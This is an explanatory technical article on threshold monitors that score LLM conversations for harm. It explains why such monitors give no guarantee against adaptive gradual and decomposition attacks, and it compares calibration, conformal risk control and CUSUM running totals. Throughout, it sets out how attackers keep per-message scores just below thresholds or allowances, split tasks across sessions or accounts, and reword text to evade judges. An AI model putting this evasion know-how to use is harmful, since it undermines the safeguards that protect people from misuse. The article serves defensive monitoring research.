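# Why threshold monitors on harm scores give no guarantee against adaptive gradual attacks

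## Harm scores, thresholds and guarantees

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually add software to catch people who try to misuse them. Much of this software has two parts. One part gives each message, reply or conversation a harm score, a number for how harmful it looks. The other is a threshold monitor, a rule that raises an alarm when the score reaches a fixed value. An alarm may block the reply, end the conversation or send it to a human reviewer. This works better against people who ask outright for something dangerous than against people who ask for it in pieces.

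Suppose a monitor scores single messages from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm at 0.7. A user wants help with a project that the assistant would refuse if it saw the whole plan, so the user asks about six parts of it in separate messages. The messages score 0.10, 0.25, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, so none of them raises an alarm. Yet the six replies together contain the help that the assistant would have refused, and a reviewer who read them together might score the conversation at 0.9. The monitor applied its rule correctly each time. Would a better score or threshold have caught this user for certain, and would it also catch a later user who knows about the improvement?

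### Where the score comes from

Harm scores usually come from a trained classifier, a model (often a small language model) fitted to labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses such classifiers to guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers can also skip the training and prompt a general-purpose language model to act as judge. The cheapest option is an internal probe, a small function, sometimes just a weighted sum, of the monitored model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds almost no cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and report in *Building Production-Ready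 Probes For Gemini* that a probe costs over 10,000 times less than a language model judge.

Developers also have to decide what to score. Kramár's team scored only prompts. Anthropic once ran separate classifiers on prompts and replies, then found that attackers could get the model to write replies that look harmless without the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to a classifier that scores the reply together with the prompt. A monitor can also score the whole conversation so far, or an account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes investigating patterns of violations, which can lead to action against the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports work on context that spans several conversations, and a stricter limit on cyber assistance for accounts the company rates as higher risk. A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier messages, sessions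 or accounts and uses it in later decisions. One that scored the invented conversation as a whole might well have stopped it, unless the user had opened a new conversation for each question.

### How developers choose the threshold

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, write the monitor down as a stopping rule. With harm scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and a threshold $\tau$, the alarm sounds at the first step $k$ where

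$$s_k \ge \tau.$$

(Their version uses a safety score, so the alarm sounds when the score drops below the threshold.) The monitor can miss attacks or flag harmless traffic. Its detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless traffic it flags. Lowering $\tau$ raises both rates.

Developers have plenty of harmless traffic but few real attacks, so they often set the threshold by the share of harmless traffic it flags. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Their final system later flagged 0.05% of a month of live traffic. Kramár and colleagues instead picked the threshold that minimised a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms on validation data, giving the most weight to false alarms on unrelated traffic.

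Suppose a developer collects $N$ harmless scores and sets the threshold just above the highest. If the next harmless score comes from the same source, and no two scores tie, it is equally likely to take any rank among the $N+1$, so it ranks highest and triggers a false alarm with probability $1/(N+1)$. With 999 harmless conversations, the false-alarm rate is one in a thousand, averaged over possible samples. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of intrusion detectors for computer systems, uses this result to show that some published false-alarm rates were determined by the size of the validation data rather than chosen by anyone.

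Confidence in a particular threshold requires more data. By the formula in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is at most 0.1%.

All of this assumes that future harmless traffic resembles the sample, which it may not. Two of Gao's thresholds, meant to give 10% false alarms, gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per check or per task. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per check will flag about 40% of harmless tasks that contain ten checks, if the checks are independent.

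### Rare attacks and false alarms

Researchers often summarize a detector's quality with one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The figure involves no threshold, and that is its weakness here. Imagine 100 harmless cases, of which 93 score below every attack and 7 score above every attack. The AUROC is 0.93. But a threshold that allows at most five false alarms must sit above all the attacks, and it catches none of them. Something close to this happened in one of Gao's experiments, on an AI agent that had just read a planted malicious instruction. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, and at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38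 cases in which the agent went on to obey. (Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and treats the sample as too small for a firm conclusion.)

A second problem comes from how rare attacks are. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are attacks, and its monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 attacks and about 1,000 harmless conversations, so roughly one alarm in twelve is real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of traffic is attacks, $D$ is the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is

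$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, $F$ dominates the result. Axelsson (1999) made this point about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. In Axelsson's hypothetical installation, 20 of a million daily log records belong to intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

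Test sets tend to hide the problem because they contain far too many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. One of their own detectors, with an AUROC of 0.879, would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one at a more realistic attack rate of 2%. Precision also depended on the kind of harmless traffic, at 11.7% against ordinary sessions and 3.9% against sessions that merely look suspicious.

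The same arithmetic applies to *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026), a method for scoring whole conversations that has a detection rate of 90.8% and a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. Its reported precision of 81.5% comes from a test set in which about 5.5% of conversations are attacks. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, precision would fall to about 7%.

An operator who cannot handle that many false alarms has to raise the threshold, and each increase lets an attacker who proceeds in small steps go further without triggering an alarm.

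### Attackers who choose their steps

A gradual attack is an attempt to obtain harmful help through many steps, each less alarming than the whole. The invented conversation was a decomposition attack, a gradual attack that splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless individually. Other gradual attacks stay on one subject and let the requests become more serious. An adaptive attacker chooses each step based on the defence and its past responses. Someone who backs off after a refusal and tries a milder wording is adapting, even without knowing how the monitor works.

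A detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks does not predict the rate against an attacker who adapts. Corll's 90.8% is an average over 588 attack conversations that existed before the test began. Of the 54 misses, 39 relied on a single kind of phrase to which the scoring formula gives little weight. An attacker who discovered this and relied only on that kind of phrase could face a detection rate near zero, while the average on the test set stayed at 90.8%. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve published defences, fully or in large part, by adapting their attacks to each one. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included adaptive attackers.

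A guarantee must hold for every strategy in a stated class, including strategies that nobody has thought of yet. Calibration comes close to guaranteeing a limit on false alarms, because ordinary users do not rearrange their questions to set off alarms. It provides no similar guarantee that adaptive attacks will be detected. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a method for setting thresholds on classifiers that screen email, controls how often legitimate messages trigger each level of response but expressly does not guarantee a detection rate. Schirmer and colleagues do bound missed detections, but their bound requires calibration examples drawn from the same distribution as the cases the monitor will process, an assumption that an adaptive attacker has every reason to violate.

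A defender has to commit to a threshold before the attacker moves, so a useful guarantee would need a single threshold that catches every attacker in the class. The weaker claim, that for every attacker there is some threshold that catches them, is nearly always true but of almost no use, because that threshold can be set after the attack at its highest score. A threshold of 0.45 would have caught the user in the invented conversation, but it would miss an attacker who peaks at 0.44.

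Even that is too easy as it stands, since a threshold of zero catches everyone by flagging everything. The claim also needs a limit $\alpha$ on false alarms and an amount of harm $H$ that the operator will not accept:

$$\exists\,\tau:\quad F(\tau)\le\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \forall\,a\in\mathcal{A}:\ \text{the alarm sounds before the harm done by } a \text{ reaches } H.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the class of attack strategies, and the guarantee covers only strategies in that class. For example, if $\mathcal{A}$ contains only attacks that use one account, the guarantee does not cover attacks that use two.

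### Three views and three conditions

Researchers disagree about how much a threshold can do against gradual attacks. Some think a well-set threshold is enough and that effort should go into improving the score. Some of the evidence for this view comes from Schirmer and colleagues, who found that a single calibrated threshold was competitive with more elaborate monitors based on sequential hypothesis testing and raised alarms earlier. They also warn that such a monitor is limited by the quality of its signal. Their tests did not include attackers who adapt to the threshold.

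Others hold that monitors must add up evidence over time. Corll points out that a weighted average of equal scores equals that same score, however long the conversation runs, so twenty mildly suspicious messages count for no more than one. A monitor that accumulates evidence can treat persistence itself as suspicious.

The most pessimistic view is that some attacks contain nothing a harm score could detect. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) cite fraudulent job applicants who used language models for cover letters and interview answers, just as thousands of honest applicants do. Brown's team still sees promise in stateful monitors that follow a user's account. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) addresses the harder case where the pieces of an attack arrive under identities that the provider cannot connect.

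Much of the disagreement is about whether three conditions hold in practice. Faithfulness means that the score never falls below the true harm by more than a known margin, even under attack. This is stronger than calibration, which requires only that the score, read as a probability, match the observed frequency of harm on average. Bounded step means that harm cannot grow by more than a known amount from one check to the next. Coverage means that the monitor observes everything that makes up the harm. If all three hold, a short proof shows that a suitable threshold stops every gradual attack in time, but that threshold may be so low that it causes more false alarms than the budget allows.

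The monitor in the invented conversation failed on coverage because it read one message at a time, and the harm came from the messages in combination. If it had read all six messages and still returned 0.45, it would have failed on faithfulness.

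## The case that a well-set threshold is enough

The case for a well-set threshold begins with a proof that covers attackers who know the threshold, see every score and send as many messages as they like. The proof assumes faithfulness, bounded step and coverage. It also assumes that an alarm stops the session at once, which is easy to overlook.

### The conditional guarantee

The derivation is this reference's own. Let $h_k$ be the total harm done by the time of check $k$, and let $H$ be the operator's limit, as before. Harm starts at zero. Suppose that the score never falls more than $e$ below the harm, so that $s_k \ge h_k - e$, and that harm grows by at most $L$ between one check and the next, with $L$ smaller than $H$. Then any threshold

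$$\tau \le H - L - e$$

stops the session before harm reaches $H$.

To see why, take a session that is still running after check $k$. No alarm has sounded, so $s_k < \tau$, and therefore

$$h_k \le s_k + e < \tau + e \le H - L.$$

Harm can grow by at most $L$ before the next check, so it stays below $H$ until then. The same holds after every check that raises no alarm. Before the first check, harm is at most $L$, which is also below $H$. When an alarm sounds, the session ends with harm still below $H$.

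With $H = 1$, $L = 0.2$ and $e = 0.1$, the highest safe threshold is 0.7. A session that passes a check has a score below 0.7, so its harm is below 0.8, and one more step leaves it below 1.0. With a threshold of 0.75, an attacker who could exploit the full scoring error and the full step size could bring harm to 0.8 with a score of 0.7, pass the check, and reach 1.0 on the next step.

If the conditions hold, an attacker gains nothing by going slowly. Someone who adds 0.01 of harm per message will still set off the alarm by the time harm reaches 0.8, because a harm of 0.8 cannot score below 0.7. Slow attacks are easier to catch than fast ones, which are the reason for the margin $L$. The alarm rule also doesn't need to keep earlier scores, as long as each new score covers the whole session so far. A defender of thresholds can therefore agree that evidence must be added up over a conversation,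 but argue that this should happen in the score rather than in the alarm rule.

Engineers already protect robots this way. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, hands control to a trusted backup controller whenever the robot could leave its safe region within the next two check periods. The design in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) shrinks the permitted region by the most that each variable can change in one time step, which is the same as subtracting $L$. Engineers can calculate this margin from a model of how the machine moves, but nobody has a comparable model of how fast a conversation can become dangerous.

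### Breaking one condition at a time

If the threshold stays at 0.7 but the score becomes less faithful, with $e = 0.4$, a harm of 1.0 can score 0.6, and the session can cross the limit without an alarm. The developer could restore the guarantee by lowering the threshold to $1 - 0.2 - 0.4 = 0.4$.

If $e$ is 0.1 again but harm can grow by up to 0.5 between checks, a session with harm just under 0.8 passes one check and may reach almost 1.3 by the next. This time the alarm sounds, but too late. The operator can still close the account but can't take back information that the user has already read. A threshold of 0.4 again fixes the problem.

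A slow response to an alarm has the same effect as a large step. If a reviewer takes an hour to respond, $L$ has to include everything the user can obtain in that hour.

Coverage is harder to repair. Let the user divide the work between two sessions that the monitor scores apart, each with a harm of 0.6 and a score of 0.6. Neither reaches 0.7, and if the harms simply add up, the total is 1.2. To be safe against $n$ such sessions, the threshold must be at most

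$$\frac{H}{n} - L - e.$$

That is 0.2 for two sessions and about 0.03 for three. For four it is negative, so no threshold works unless it flags everything.

The proof is only as reliable as the values of $L$ and $e$, and a developer cannot read either directly from a classifier. *BarrierSteer* (2026) describes a method for steering a model's internal state towards a region that the method has learned to treat as safe. The paper says that a worst-case guarantee would need a perfect classifier, which it considers unrealistic because safety data are finite and the space of possible outputs is enormous. Developers who still want a guarantee usually settle for one about averages.

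### Setting the threshold from labelled data

The standard tool is risk control, a way of choosing a threshold so that the average rate of some error stays below a chosen limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved the general result, and Schirmer and colleagues apply it to monitors. To limit missed attacks, a developer collects $n$ harmful conversations and counts, for each candidate threshold, the number $M(\tau)$ that never reach it. The developer then picks the highest threshold for which

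$$\frac{M(\tau) + 1}{n + 1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable miss rate. With 99 harmful conversations and a limit of 5%, that is the highest threshold that misses no more than four of them.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next harmful conversation as a miss in advance. The chosen threshold is therefore never higher than the one the developer would have picked with all $n+1$ conversations in hand, which misses at most a share $\varepsilon$ of them. If the new conversation is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, the chance of missing it is at most $\varepsilon$. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new conversation in among the old ones does not change any probabilities.

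The guarantee holds on average over both possible calibration samples and attacks. Schirmer's team also describe a stricter version, which keeps the miss rate below $\varepsilon$ for all but a small, chosen share of calibration samples but requires a more cautious threshold. *CORA* (2026) applies the method to software agents that operate mobile phones, to cap the average share of harmful actions that they carry out without confirmation.

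A small calibration sample can make the guarantee useless. With 18 harmful examples, the bound on the miss rate is $1/19$, or 5.3%, even for a threshold that misses none of them, so a 5% limit forces the monitor to flag everything. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested 23 judges, a mix of classifiers and language models, on instructions to AI agents. The data had only 35 harmful instructions, and each split used half of them for calibration. At a 5% limit, all 23 judges blocked everything. At 10%, one of the better judges missed 1% of the harmful instructions and blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

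### How the simple monitor compares

Schirmer and colleagues compared single thresholds with the e-valuator, a more elaborate monitor that trains a separate estimator for each step and combines the results into a running statistical test. They first used math problems, where a wrong solution stood in for harm. They monitored two models, one that solved 90% of the problems and one that solved 26%, and used a third model to score each step for correctness. The thresholds flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average. The versions of the e-valuator caught more wrong solutions but much later, and one version exceeded its false-alarm limit at the two strictest settings on the weaker model.

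The team then tested the thresholds on harmful content. On single exchanges, with a classifier trained for that task, the thresholds detected nearly all the harmful replies. The other dataset is closer to a gradual attack because people had tried over several turns to get harmful replies out of a model. The safety classifier Llama Guard scored the conversation so far at each turn. Here the detection rate stayed below 80%. An e-valuator caught the most, although the thresholds again raised alarms earlier.

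A further experiment supports the idea that effort should go into the score, because changing the score affected detection far more than changing the alarm rule did. The researchers returned to mathematics and replaced the separate scoring model with the probabilities that the monitored model already assigns to its own words. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, detection fell from over 90% to about 50% for both thresholds and e-valuators.

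The comparisons above are decent evidence that a threshold loses little of the information in a score, at least on recorded data. They are weaker evidence about catching attacks, because the researchers set all the monitors to limit false alarms, not misses. They tested a limit on misses only in mathematics, where it held, but strict limits brought high false-alarm rates.

### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the calibration

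Changes in harmless traffic can already upset a calibrated threshold, as *Beyond AUROC* (2026) also warns. An adaptive attacker makes matters much worse.

Suppose a monitor misses only 5% of harmful conversations. An attacker who can make 25 independent attempts without losing the account has a 72% chance that at least one gets through ($1 - 0.95^{25}$), even though each attempt has only a 5% chance. After one success, the attacker can reuse the version that worked, and the miss rate for that person's conversations may be close to 100%. The new conversation's score is no longer equally likely to hold any of the $n+1$ ranks, because the attacker picked the conversation for its low score.

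*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds how much of such a guarantee can be lost. The bound depends on the total variation distance between the calibration data and the new data, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. This distance may be small when harmless traffic drifts a little, but an attacker who sends only conversations of a kind that was rare in the calibration set can push it close to 1, which leaves nothing of the guarantee. A developer can't find the worst distance by trying out attacks because, as *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) points out, the result of a tested attack is never a certificate against a stronger, untested one.

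Researchers have found ways to restore the guarantee, but each requires a limit on what the attacker can do. In *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024) consider people who change their behaviour in response to a model, as loan applicants do when they learn how a lender scores them. Their method starts from a list of possible reactions and calibrates on the worst score any of them could produce for each example. The guarantee then holds for every reaction on the list, and for other reactions it weakens the further they are from the nearest listed one.

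Ray instead limits how much of the judge's input an attacker can change. If such changes can raise the miss rate by at most $\eta$ at any step, and the developer has calibrated for a total risk of $\delta$ over $m$ steps, the risk under attack is at most $\delta + m\eta$. The developer can bring the risk back to $\delta$ by calibrating each step to $\delta/m - \eta$ instead of $\delta/m$, much as the proof subtracts $e$. This works only if someone has verified that $\eta$ is smaller than $\delta/m$. For a total risk of 5% over ten steps, $\eta$ must be below half a percentage point. In Ray's test, at one fixed threshold, a single inserted phrase raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges.

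### Results against people and scripts that tried to evade

Defenders of thresholds can fairly argue that real attackers have limited time and skill, so a monitor with no proven guarantee may still stop nearly all of them. The best large-scale evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic. Their final system scores each reply in context as the model writes it, so little text can appear between checks. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in some field. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work. An attack counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No attack got answers to all eight at that level of detail.

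These human testers could see what the system refused and try something else, so the result is better evidence about adaptive attackers than any score on recorded data. The project also shows how much a better score can help. In an earlier comparison, the researchers set two systems to refuse the same small share of ordinary chats. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the system that scored prompts and replies separately, and 2 in 226,000 against the one that scored them together, less than half the rate.

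Still, experts working outside the test programme, with considerable effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version. The tests also required one method that works on many questions. They do not show how often someone could get a single answer, or what happens when a user spreads a task over several accounts.

Jin (2026) tested *HoneyRoute*, a gateway that scores each incoming message and diverts suspicious users to a decoy model. Jin had a language model write 55 gradual attacks, in which innocuous messages lead up to a harmful request, and 45 harmless conversations. After setting the thresholds on 20 of each, Jin tested the system on the rest. It caught all 35 remaining attacks, after 2.8 messages on average, and flagged 8% of the harmless conversations.

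The rule behind this result combined a threshold on single messages with a test for rising scores across the session. That makes it a stateful monitor, so the 35 catches can't all be credited to the threshold. The threshold alone also did well on the calibration conversations. When Jin raised it from 1.0 (the original alarm level) to 1.2, it caught as many attacks as before, and false alarms fell from 65% to 15%.

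In a separate experiment, Jin told the attacking model about the defence and instructed it to pace its requests to escape detection. The gateway caught all of the first nine conversations and, after recalibration, 42 of another 43. In the one it missed, the final harmful request scored below the threshold. Jin concludes that the score depends on content rather than pacing, because even a slow attacker must eventually make the harmful request, and that request scores high. In another test, an attacker who could see the scores reworded 40 detected attacks, keeping the lowest-scoring of five versions in each of four rounds, and got only one below the threshold.

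If Jin is right, patience does not help the attacker, just as in the proof. But the argument applies only to harmful requests that arrive in one piece, not to decomposition attacks.

The samples are also small. Even if the 35 attacks were a random sample of real ones, catching all of them would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 8%, at 95% confidence. The 8% false-alarm rate comes from 2 conversations out of 25, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%. If the true rate is 8% and one conversation in a thousand is an attack, only about one alarm in 80 would be real.

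The origin of the attacks matters more than their number. A language model wrote all 35 attacks, the harmless conversations, and the 52 conversations meant to evade detection. The model had information about the defence, but Jin replayed the conversations as fixed scripts, so it could not adjust them message by message in response to the defence. The only attack sequences written by people were four published ones, and the gateway flagged each at its first message. Jin also did not test an attacker who sends many queries to find the threshold.

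HoneyRoute's false alarms also show that there may be little room for the margins in the proof. In Jin's first set of scripts, the original threshold caught all 14 attacks but flagged 73% of the harmless conversations. A guarantee would require setting the threshold $L + e$ below the danger level, but Jin had to raise it from 1.0 to 1.2. Lowering it again to add a margin would bring the false alarms back, because the harmless conversations in that set averaged between 0.92 and 0.99 at every turn.

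## The case for adding up evidence over a conversation

Lowering the threshold catches more of the attackers who were staying just below it, but false alarms limit how far an operator can lower it. A monitor can instead add up evidence from one message to the next. Supporters of this approach think the scores are good enough, but monitors lose information by judging each message alone or by averaging the scores.

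### Why an average cannot build up

An average seems a natural way to turn many message scores into one score for the conversation. Corll examined a version that gives later messages more weight, rising evenly from 1 for the first message to 2 for the last. With scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the conversation scores

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If every message scores 0.5, the weighted average is 0.5 whatever the weights and however long the conversation runs, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.7 never raises an alarm. Five of the nine attacks that Corll wrote by hand had suspicious phrases in every user message but averaged only 0.3 to 0.5.

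Averaging doesn't help when scores are unequal either, because no average can exceed the highest score in it. If the average reaches 0.7, at least one message must have reached 0.7 too. Averaging therefore catches nothing that the same threshold on single messages would miss. It also misses some attacks that the single-message threshold would catch, because harmless messages pull the average down.

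### Peak plus accumulation

Corll's replacement starts from the highest message score and adds to it:

$$\min\bigl(1,\ \max_i s_i + 0.45\,m + 0.15\,(c-1) + \text{bonuses}\bigr).$$

Here $m$ is the share of messages that score above zero, and $c$ is the number of different kinds of suspicious phrase, assuming there is at least one. A conversation gets a bonus of 0.2 if its scores keep rising, and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same text.

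If each of a conversation's four messages scores 0.5 for the same kind of phrase, the peak is 0.5 and the share of suspicious messages is 1. A single kind of phrase adds nothing, so the conversation scores $0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95$, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.7. If only one message in four is suspicious and it scores 0.3, the conversation scores about 0.41 and passes.

Persistence raises the formula's score only up to a point. Because $m$ is a share, twenty messages at 0.5 also score 0.95, and harmless messages lower the score. Of the 54 attacks that the formula missed in Corll's main test, 15 began with harmless messages that lowered the share.

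That test gave the detection rate of 90.8% and the false-alarm rate of 1.2% mentioned earlier. The false-alarm rate is more trustworthy because 10,000 of the 10,066 harmless conversations came from real users, while the attacks were artificial. Apart from the nine handwritten ones, Corll assembled all 588 attacks from sentences in a public collection of jailbreak prompts, choosing sentences from categories that the detector looks for. The detector scores messages by matching fixed text patterns, so this choice meant that nearly every attack contained text it could match.

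In Corll's tuning results, raising the weight on persistence from 0.375 to 0.4 lifted detection from 77.4% to 89.8%. Many of the attacks used only a kind of phrase worth 0.3, and adding 0.4 brings their score exactly to the threshold of 0.7.

Corll also tried the formula on two collections of attacks written in innocuous language: SafeMTData, a set of gradual attacks, and attacks from Anthropic's hh-rlhf data, in which people try to talk a model into misbehaving. The formula and the weighted average both detected 0% of the attacks in each collection, because the language matched none of the suspicious patterns and so there was nothing to add up.

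Adding up scores over many messages can reveal attacks whose scores differ only slightly from those of harmless traffic. But an alarm rule that receives only scores has to treat two conversations with the same scores alike. If attacks produce the same pattern of scores as harmless traffic, any such rule flags both at the same rate, however it adds up the scores.

### A running total

The standard tool for small, persistent differences is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 as a way to notice when a production process has shifted. After each message, the monitor updates a total $C$, which starts at zero:

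$$C \leftarrow \max(0,\ C + s - k).$$

The alarm sounds when the total $C$ reaches a limit $b$. A message that scores above the allowance $k$ adds the excess to the total, and one that scores below it subtracts the shortfall. The total never drops below zero, so a long harmless opening does not offset high scores later.

With $k = 0.1$ and $b = 1$, this rule would have caught the user in the invented six-message conversation. The messages scored 0.10, 0.25, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, which take the total to 0, 0.15, 0.25, 0.50, 0.80 and 1.15. The alarm sounds at the sixth message, although no single score comes near 0.7. If the monitor checks each message before the assistant replies, the user gets answers to only the first five messages.

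Figures from JMP, a maker of statistical software, show that in quality control CUSUM detects small shifts sooner than a chart that tests each measurement alone. When a process shifts by one standard deviation, CUSUM takes about 10 measurements on average to detect it, and the simpler chart takes about 44. CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms, one in 465 measurements compared with one in 370. For shifts of three standard deviations or more, the simpler chart is slightly faster.

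### What can pass without an alarm

CUSUM also limits an attacker who knows $k$ and $b$ and sees every score. Each message raises the total by at least $s - k$, since taking the maximum with zero can only make the result larger. After $n$ messages, therefore,

$$C_n \ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i - kn.$$

If no alarm has sounded, $C_n$ is below $b$, and so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i < kn + b.$$

This holds whatever order the attacker sends the messages in, even if they mix in harmless ones to bring the total down. With $k = 0.1$ and $b = 1$, the scores of 50 messages can add up to almost 6 without an alarm. A threshold of 0.7 on single messages would let the scores add up to almost 35.

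The limit still grows with every message, and the operator cannot stop this by setting $k$ to zero, because $k$ has to be higher than the average score of harmless messages. Suppose that average is 0.15 and $k$ is 0.1. The total then climbs by about 0.05 per message, and a typical harmless user sets off the alarm after about 20 messages. Even if $k$ equals the average, chance fluctuations will carry the total to $b$ in many long conversations, so the operator needs some margin as well.

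An attacker whose messages score no more than $k$ can therefore continue forever. CUSUM lowers the average score an attacker can keep up to about $k$, from just under $\tau$ with a threshold on single messages. The size of this drop depends on how far harmless scores lie below the threshold. In the example, the drop is large, from 0.7 to 0.1. It would have been small for Jin's HoneyRoute, where harmless conversations scored so close to the threshold of 1.2 that $k$ would have to be about 1.

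Limiting false alarms also raises $b$. According to *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018), which studies attacks on power networks, strict limits on false alarms require a high alarm level, which makes stealthy attacks more effective. In a long conversation, a higher $b$ matters less than $k$, because the bound includes $b$ only once but $k$ for every message. Normal scores can also change over time. According to *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), developers may have to suspend their old calibration guarantees and rebuild them after a lasting change in traffic.

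More importantly, the bound limits the total score, and the operator cares about harm. Suppose that the harm in each message exceeds its score by at most $e$, and that the harms simply add up. The total harm that can pass without an alarm is then below

$$(k + e)\,n + b.$$

With $e = 0.1$, the figure for 50 messages rises from 6 to 11. To keep harm below a fixed limit, the operator would also have to cap the number of messages. A limit of 5 would allow only 20 messages, and the cap would have to cover all the user's conversations, because the user could otherwise start a new one. The calculation also assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each answer, but answers that are each nearly harmless may be dangerous together.

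*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) proves a bound on the error an attacker can cause by falsifying a machine's sensor readings without ever triggering an alarm. At false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, the bound was at least twice as large when the detector tested each reading alone as when it used CUSUM, which keeps a running sum across readings. But the proof requires a stable system, in which the effects of old disturbances fade. In an unstable system, the error can grow without limit. Conversations look more like the unstable case, because a user can keep every answer.

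### How running totals perform on real scores

Among rules that raise false alarms equally rarely, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay in detecting a change. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) point out in *Breaking the Assumptions* that this depends on the amounts the monitor adds at each step being negative on average in harmless conversations and positive on average once an attack begins. An adaptive attacker can try to violate this condition, but in the paper's experiment it failed without any such effort.

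The researchers ran CUSUM on 6,000 four-turn conversations with six open-weight models. The attacks spread a harmful goal over polite messages and were not designed with the monitor in mind. They succeeded in 2,526 conversations, and the monitor raised an alarm in 306 of those (12.1%). It also flagged 15.1% of the conversations in which the model did not give in, so alarms were no more common when an attack succeeded. All 6,000 conversations seem to have been attempted attacks, so the 15.1% is weak evidence of how often the monitor would flag ordinary users.

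This is a hard test for a running total because four turns give it little time to build up. The choice of score may matter even more. A keyword scorer rated half the conversations and a language model rated the other half. Pratap and colleagues report only the combined result, so a good scorer might have done much better than 12.1%.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detected 89.7% of the attacks in SafeMTData, a collection on which Corll's formula failed completely, with 8.0% false alarms. The system takes a risk score from the activations of a language model that has read the conversation so far, and adds up these scores with CUSUM. When the total approaches the alarm level, a small network also simulates how the conversation might continue, and the system can raise the alarm early. This result suggests that Corll's formula failed on these attacks mainly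 because its scores, which relied on text patterns, missed evidence that was present in the conversations.

Yan and colleagues tested the system on a larger collection of attacks with different parts removed. Without CUSUM, detection rose from 88.7% to 93.8%, but false alarms rose from 7.9% to 13.8%. Adding up evidence therefore helped by filtering out isolated high scores, which is useful when most alarms are false, but it did not find more attacks. The context from earlier turns mattered far more. A network that followed the sequence of turns had an AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.517, barely better than chance, for one that processed each turn separately.

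The false-alarm rates are probably optimistic because a language model wrote the harmless conversations, on the same topics as the attacks, and the researchers replaced any that one of three safety classifiers flagged. They also did not test attackers who knew about SafeDream and tried to keep its total low.

### Judging the whole history

Because context matters so much, a developer can have a model read the earlier messages directly instead of adding up separate scores. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this without training a new model. For each new message, it prompts a language model to rate the message from 1 to 5 and, separately, to judge whether the conversation as a whole shows harmful intent. Only when there are signs of risk, or late in the conversation, does it use a third prompt to check whether the assistant's latest reply could help someone do harm.

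The monitor starts with the current message's rating and adds a penalty if the previous check of the history or of the reply was positive. This penalty counts fully when the current message is rated 1 and not at all when it is rated 5, so history matters most when the message itself looks harmless. The monitor adds a further penalty if the combined score has not fallen over three consecutive turns. If the score is above 3.5, the assistant refuses the message and everything after it in that conversation. Between 2 and 3.5, it answers under extra safety constraints.

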